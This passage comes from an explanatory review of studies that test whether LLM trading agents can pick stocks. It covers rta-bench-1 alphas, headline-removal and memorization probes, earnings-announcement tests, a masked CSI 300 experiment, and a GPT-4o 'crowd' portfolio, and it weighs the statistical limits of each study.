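None of the 91 alphas was significant, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. Any single run is too short to rule out a useful alpha. The average across all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. These agents probably had no positive alpha on average, at least with this prompt and these stocks.

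Wang also reports that market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. This calculation adds up the sizes of the parts and ignores their signs. In the worked example, exposure would account for 7.5 of 9 points, or 83%, whether alpha was +1.5% or −1.5%. The remaining 22% in the median run could therefore be a loss from picking stocks rather than a profit.

The individual decisions support the same conclusion. An agent choosing at random within sectors should average the 50th percentile of the random swaps. The 91 runs averaged the 54th. Seven ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, when chance alone would put between four and five in each group. Whole portfolios averaged the 48th percentile when ranked against versions with each holding swapped for another in its sector.

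Wang concludes that the agents sold too early, because the stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days. But most stocks on a list of today's largest companies beat SPY in past years. After 20 days, the stocks the agents bought had beaten SPY by 1.01% and those they sold by 0.94%, so the choice between buying and selling made almost no difference.

Luck also affects comparisons between models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices, had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best model's average return was only 8.7 points higher than the worst model's. A leaderboard with one run per model would often rank the models in the wrong order.

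### Runs without headlines

All five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good news, but the benchmark's news score had a rank correlation of 0.004 with a stock's excess return over SPY in the following five days.

To test whether the news helped, Wang removed the headlines from blind runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Across 18 pairs of runs, the return changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). Giving each stock another company's headlines changed it by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). The experiment found no sign that correct news helped, but the intervals are wide enough that it could have raised the return by a few points.

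The agents also reacted to bad news less than their explanations suggested. They gave news as a reason for 29% of their decisions. When stocks they held had a bad headline, they sold 31.4% of them. With the headlines hidden, they still sold 31.2% of such stocks, presumably because the price had already fallen.

### Remembering 2022 without profiting from it

Wang tested the models' memory by giving them a company's name and a 20-day period and asking how the stock had moved. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the interval included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recalled the 2022 moves fairly well (a correlation of 0.52), while Llama 3.2 3B showed no memory of them (0.06).

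Yet GPT-5.6 Luna forecast no better with the company's name and recent data than with the data alone. The probe doesn't show why the name didn't help, and a different prompt might have led the model to use what it remembered.

The agents invested more when they saw real names and dates. Across 43 pairs of runs, their $\beta_M$ was 0.21 higher on average, and it was higher in 38 of the pairs. That increase adds about 3.6 percentage points to the return in a year like 2020 and subtracts about 3.9 in one like 2022. A researcher who compared only the raw returns of named and blind runs in a rising market could easily mistake this extra exposure for memory. Comparing their alphas largely avoids the problem.

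Prompt instructions also affected market exposure more than stock picking. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets reduced the share it held in stocks by 30 percentage points, but no rule in that experiment improved its choice of stocks.

### Earnings announcements and bad news

A portfolio's yearly return could hide skill that an agent has only at certain moments. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang therefore tested agents on 598 scheduled earnings announcements and 409 days on which a stock fell at least 3% after bad news, using the same 56 companies and three periods.

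Before an earnings announcement, each agent received recent headlines and prices, and often competitors' results. It could buy, sell short or do nothing, and any trade ended at the close on the day the market reacted. The study compared the agents with simple alternatives, including buying before every announcement and a logistic regression on the same numbers.

Buying before every announcement earned an average of 18 bp after costs, but this came almost entirely from 2020, when it earned 71 bp. In 2026 it lost 33 bp. The agents mostly bought too, so their results rose and fell with those of this rule. No agent beat the alternatives after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the logistic regression had a higher alpha than the main agent for every model, with and without names.

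GPT-5.6 Luna did better when given only the ticker symbol and the dates. It predicted the direction of 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The first figure is well above chance, since roughly 52% of the announcements led to a positive return over SPY. The drop of 5.9 points is less certain, because with 137 announcements after the cutoff, its standard error is nearly 5 points. The model may also have remembered only that a company had a good year, not how its stock reacted to a particular announcement.

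Gemini 3.5 Flash shows the clearest sign of having profited from memory. Its alpha per announcement was higher when it was given the company's name, and the table shows by how much.

| Announcements | Named minus blind | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the training cutoff | +30.3 bp | +16.5 to +46.2 |
| After the training cutoff | −22.0 bp | −44.9 to +0.2 |

The gap fell by 52 bp, with a standard error of about 14. A general change in the market can't easily explain the reversal, because both runs in each pair traded the same announcements. But this was the most striking of several comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.2 3B, names changed the result by no more than 7 bp in either period. Wang did not run the ticker-and-date probe on Gemini, so the evidence that it remembered these outcomes is indirect.

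The bad-news test measured whether an agent could tell when a price had fallen too far. Buying at the next open in all 409 cases and holding for 20 trading days beat the average of the 56 stocks by 0.94%, again mostly in 2020, but the alpha was not significant. No agent chose stocks better than this rule did, and some bought almost every time. With names shown, Gemini judged 368 of the 385 falls it assessed to be larger than the news justified, and bought in 96% of cases.

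Seeing company names seemed to help here too, but for most models the advantage did not shrink after the cutoff. The agents may have used general knowledge about the companies, which masking removes along with memory. Memory is a better explanation for their warnings about the 2020 crash. When one stock would fall by a further 10% and another wouldn't, Gemini's warnings ranked the pair correctly 73% of the time with names and 57% without.

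No agent reliably made money on events from July 2026 onwards, which came after every model's cutoff. That test included only 75 earnings announcements and 53 price falls, which may be too few to detect a small advantage.

### Masked Chinese stocks

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested larger models on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. Ten models traded from January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates hidden. They could look up prices and trading volumes but got no news. To check the masking, the researchers asked ten language models to identify the stock and the date. Even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days, the best model succeeded 1.5% of the time.

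Wang's regression estimates one set of exposures for a whole run. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate exposures every day from the stocks in the portfolio, which handles an agent that often changes its holdings:

$$R_t = f_t + \sum_k X_{k,t-1}\,\lambda_{k,t} + \sum_i w_{i,t-1}\,\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The first term, $f_t$, is the return common to all the stocks that day. In the second term, $X_k$ is the portfolio's exposure to style $k$, such as momentum or volatility, and $\lambda_k$ is that style's return. In the last term, $w_i$ is the weight of stock $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of its return that neither the market nor the styles explain. This term is the contribution from stock selection.

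The table shows five of the ten models. Contributions are in percentage points over the whole period, and turnover is roughly how many times a year the agent traded the value of its portfolio.

| Model | Common return | Style | Selection | Total | Yearly turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 32 |
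| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 101 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 85 |

Every model gained from the market and from its style exposures, but nine of the ten lost money on stock picking. Over little more than two years, a stock-picking result of a few points either way could be chance. The worst models lost much more than that, but poor picks may not be the only cause, because the four with the largest losses also traded the most. A round trip cost 20 bp, so a turnover of 100 would cost 10% to 20% a year, depending on how turnover is defined. If the totals are net of trading costs, those costs are included in the stock-picking losses.

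The study's main ranking uses each model's median total return instead of the averages above. Half of the models beat the index on that measure, but the ranking alone would have hidden most of these findings. GPT-5.5, for example, ranked second with a median return of 61.3%, but sixth by stock selection.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether names alone could prompt a model to trade. They gave Step-3.5-Flash, another Chinese model, its account details and a list of stocks, but no prices. It bought shares when the list showed real ticker symbols and kept its money in cash when the symbols were masked. Its associations with the companies were enough to make it trade, but those trades lost 0.16% in the median run.

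### A crowd that chose the same stocks

A trading agent's return can still look like skill after masking and factor regressions. QuantPedia's *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes an experiment by Steven Edwards, who asked GPT-4o to play 100 investors with different philosophies. Each investor picked 50 US stocks, and the 50 most popular formed a portfolio. From January 2024, after the model's cutoff, the portfolio weighted by market value returned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days, compared with 15.3% for SPY. After a regression on six factors, its alpha was still about 10% a year, with a t-statistic of 3.27.

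However, a single neutral prompt produced 92% of the same stocks as the crowd. Edwards concludes that the model mainly named companies that appear often in the media, and that the alpha most likely came from large technology stocks during the AI boom. The regression includes factors such as size, value and momentum, but none of them isolates large technology stocks.

The t-statistic also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It treats 561 days of returns as many separate observations, although they largely follow from one set of choices. If large technology companies have two very good years, a portfolio that favours them will have a high alpha on many days. A comparison with random technology companies of similar size would show whether GPT-4o had chosen well within the group. (Weighting by market value can add look-ahead bias of its own, if the values date from after the start of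 the test.)

The experiment rules out memory of the later returns much better than it rules out luck. ChatGPT's household portfolios had a similar concentration.

### How far these results reach

The studies provide little evidence that a general-purpose agent can pick large stocks from public prices and news, but they cover a narrow range of agents. The models in rta-bench-1 were small or mid-size and made each decision in a single call, without tools or long-term memory. Zhu and colleagues used larger models but gave them no news. Neither study includes more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

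The short periods matter most when judging individual agents. With a standard error of 7.2 points, an agent with a true alpha of 5% a year would usually fail a one-year test of statistical significance. The average over 91 runs is more precise, but a few poor models could hide a good one. The results also may not apply to an agent that has its own data or a signal its builder has already tested.

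### Why small-stock drift remains possible

These studies traded almost entirely large companies, so their results don't contradict the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found in small ones. The evidence agrees where it overlaps, since trading on GPT-4's headline scores earned essentially nothing in the largest third of companies, and Wang found nothing measurable left in the price at the next open.

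Wang followed the prices of all 56 companies after 341 earnings and guidance headlines in 2026. Prices moved 0.54% in the direction of the news within about an hour. A trader who entered then and held until the next day's close would have earned 0.24% after costs, and one who waited for the next open to enter would have earned 0.16%. Neither return is statistically distinguishable from zero. The headlines contained useful information about these companies, but prices already reflected most of it before the agents could trade.

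Small companies have fewer analysts and less trading, so their prices may take longer to adjust to news. The agents in rta-bench-1 would have been poorly placed to profit from that delay even with small stocks on the list. Most of the profit in the GPT-4 test came from selling short after bad news, which these agents could not do in the main runs. The price drift after news also faded within about two days, while the agents made decisions only once every five days. GPT-4's portfolio was spread across about 90 stocks a day, whereas an agent limited to ten is far more exposed to chance events at any one company.
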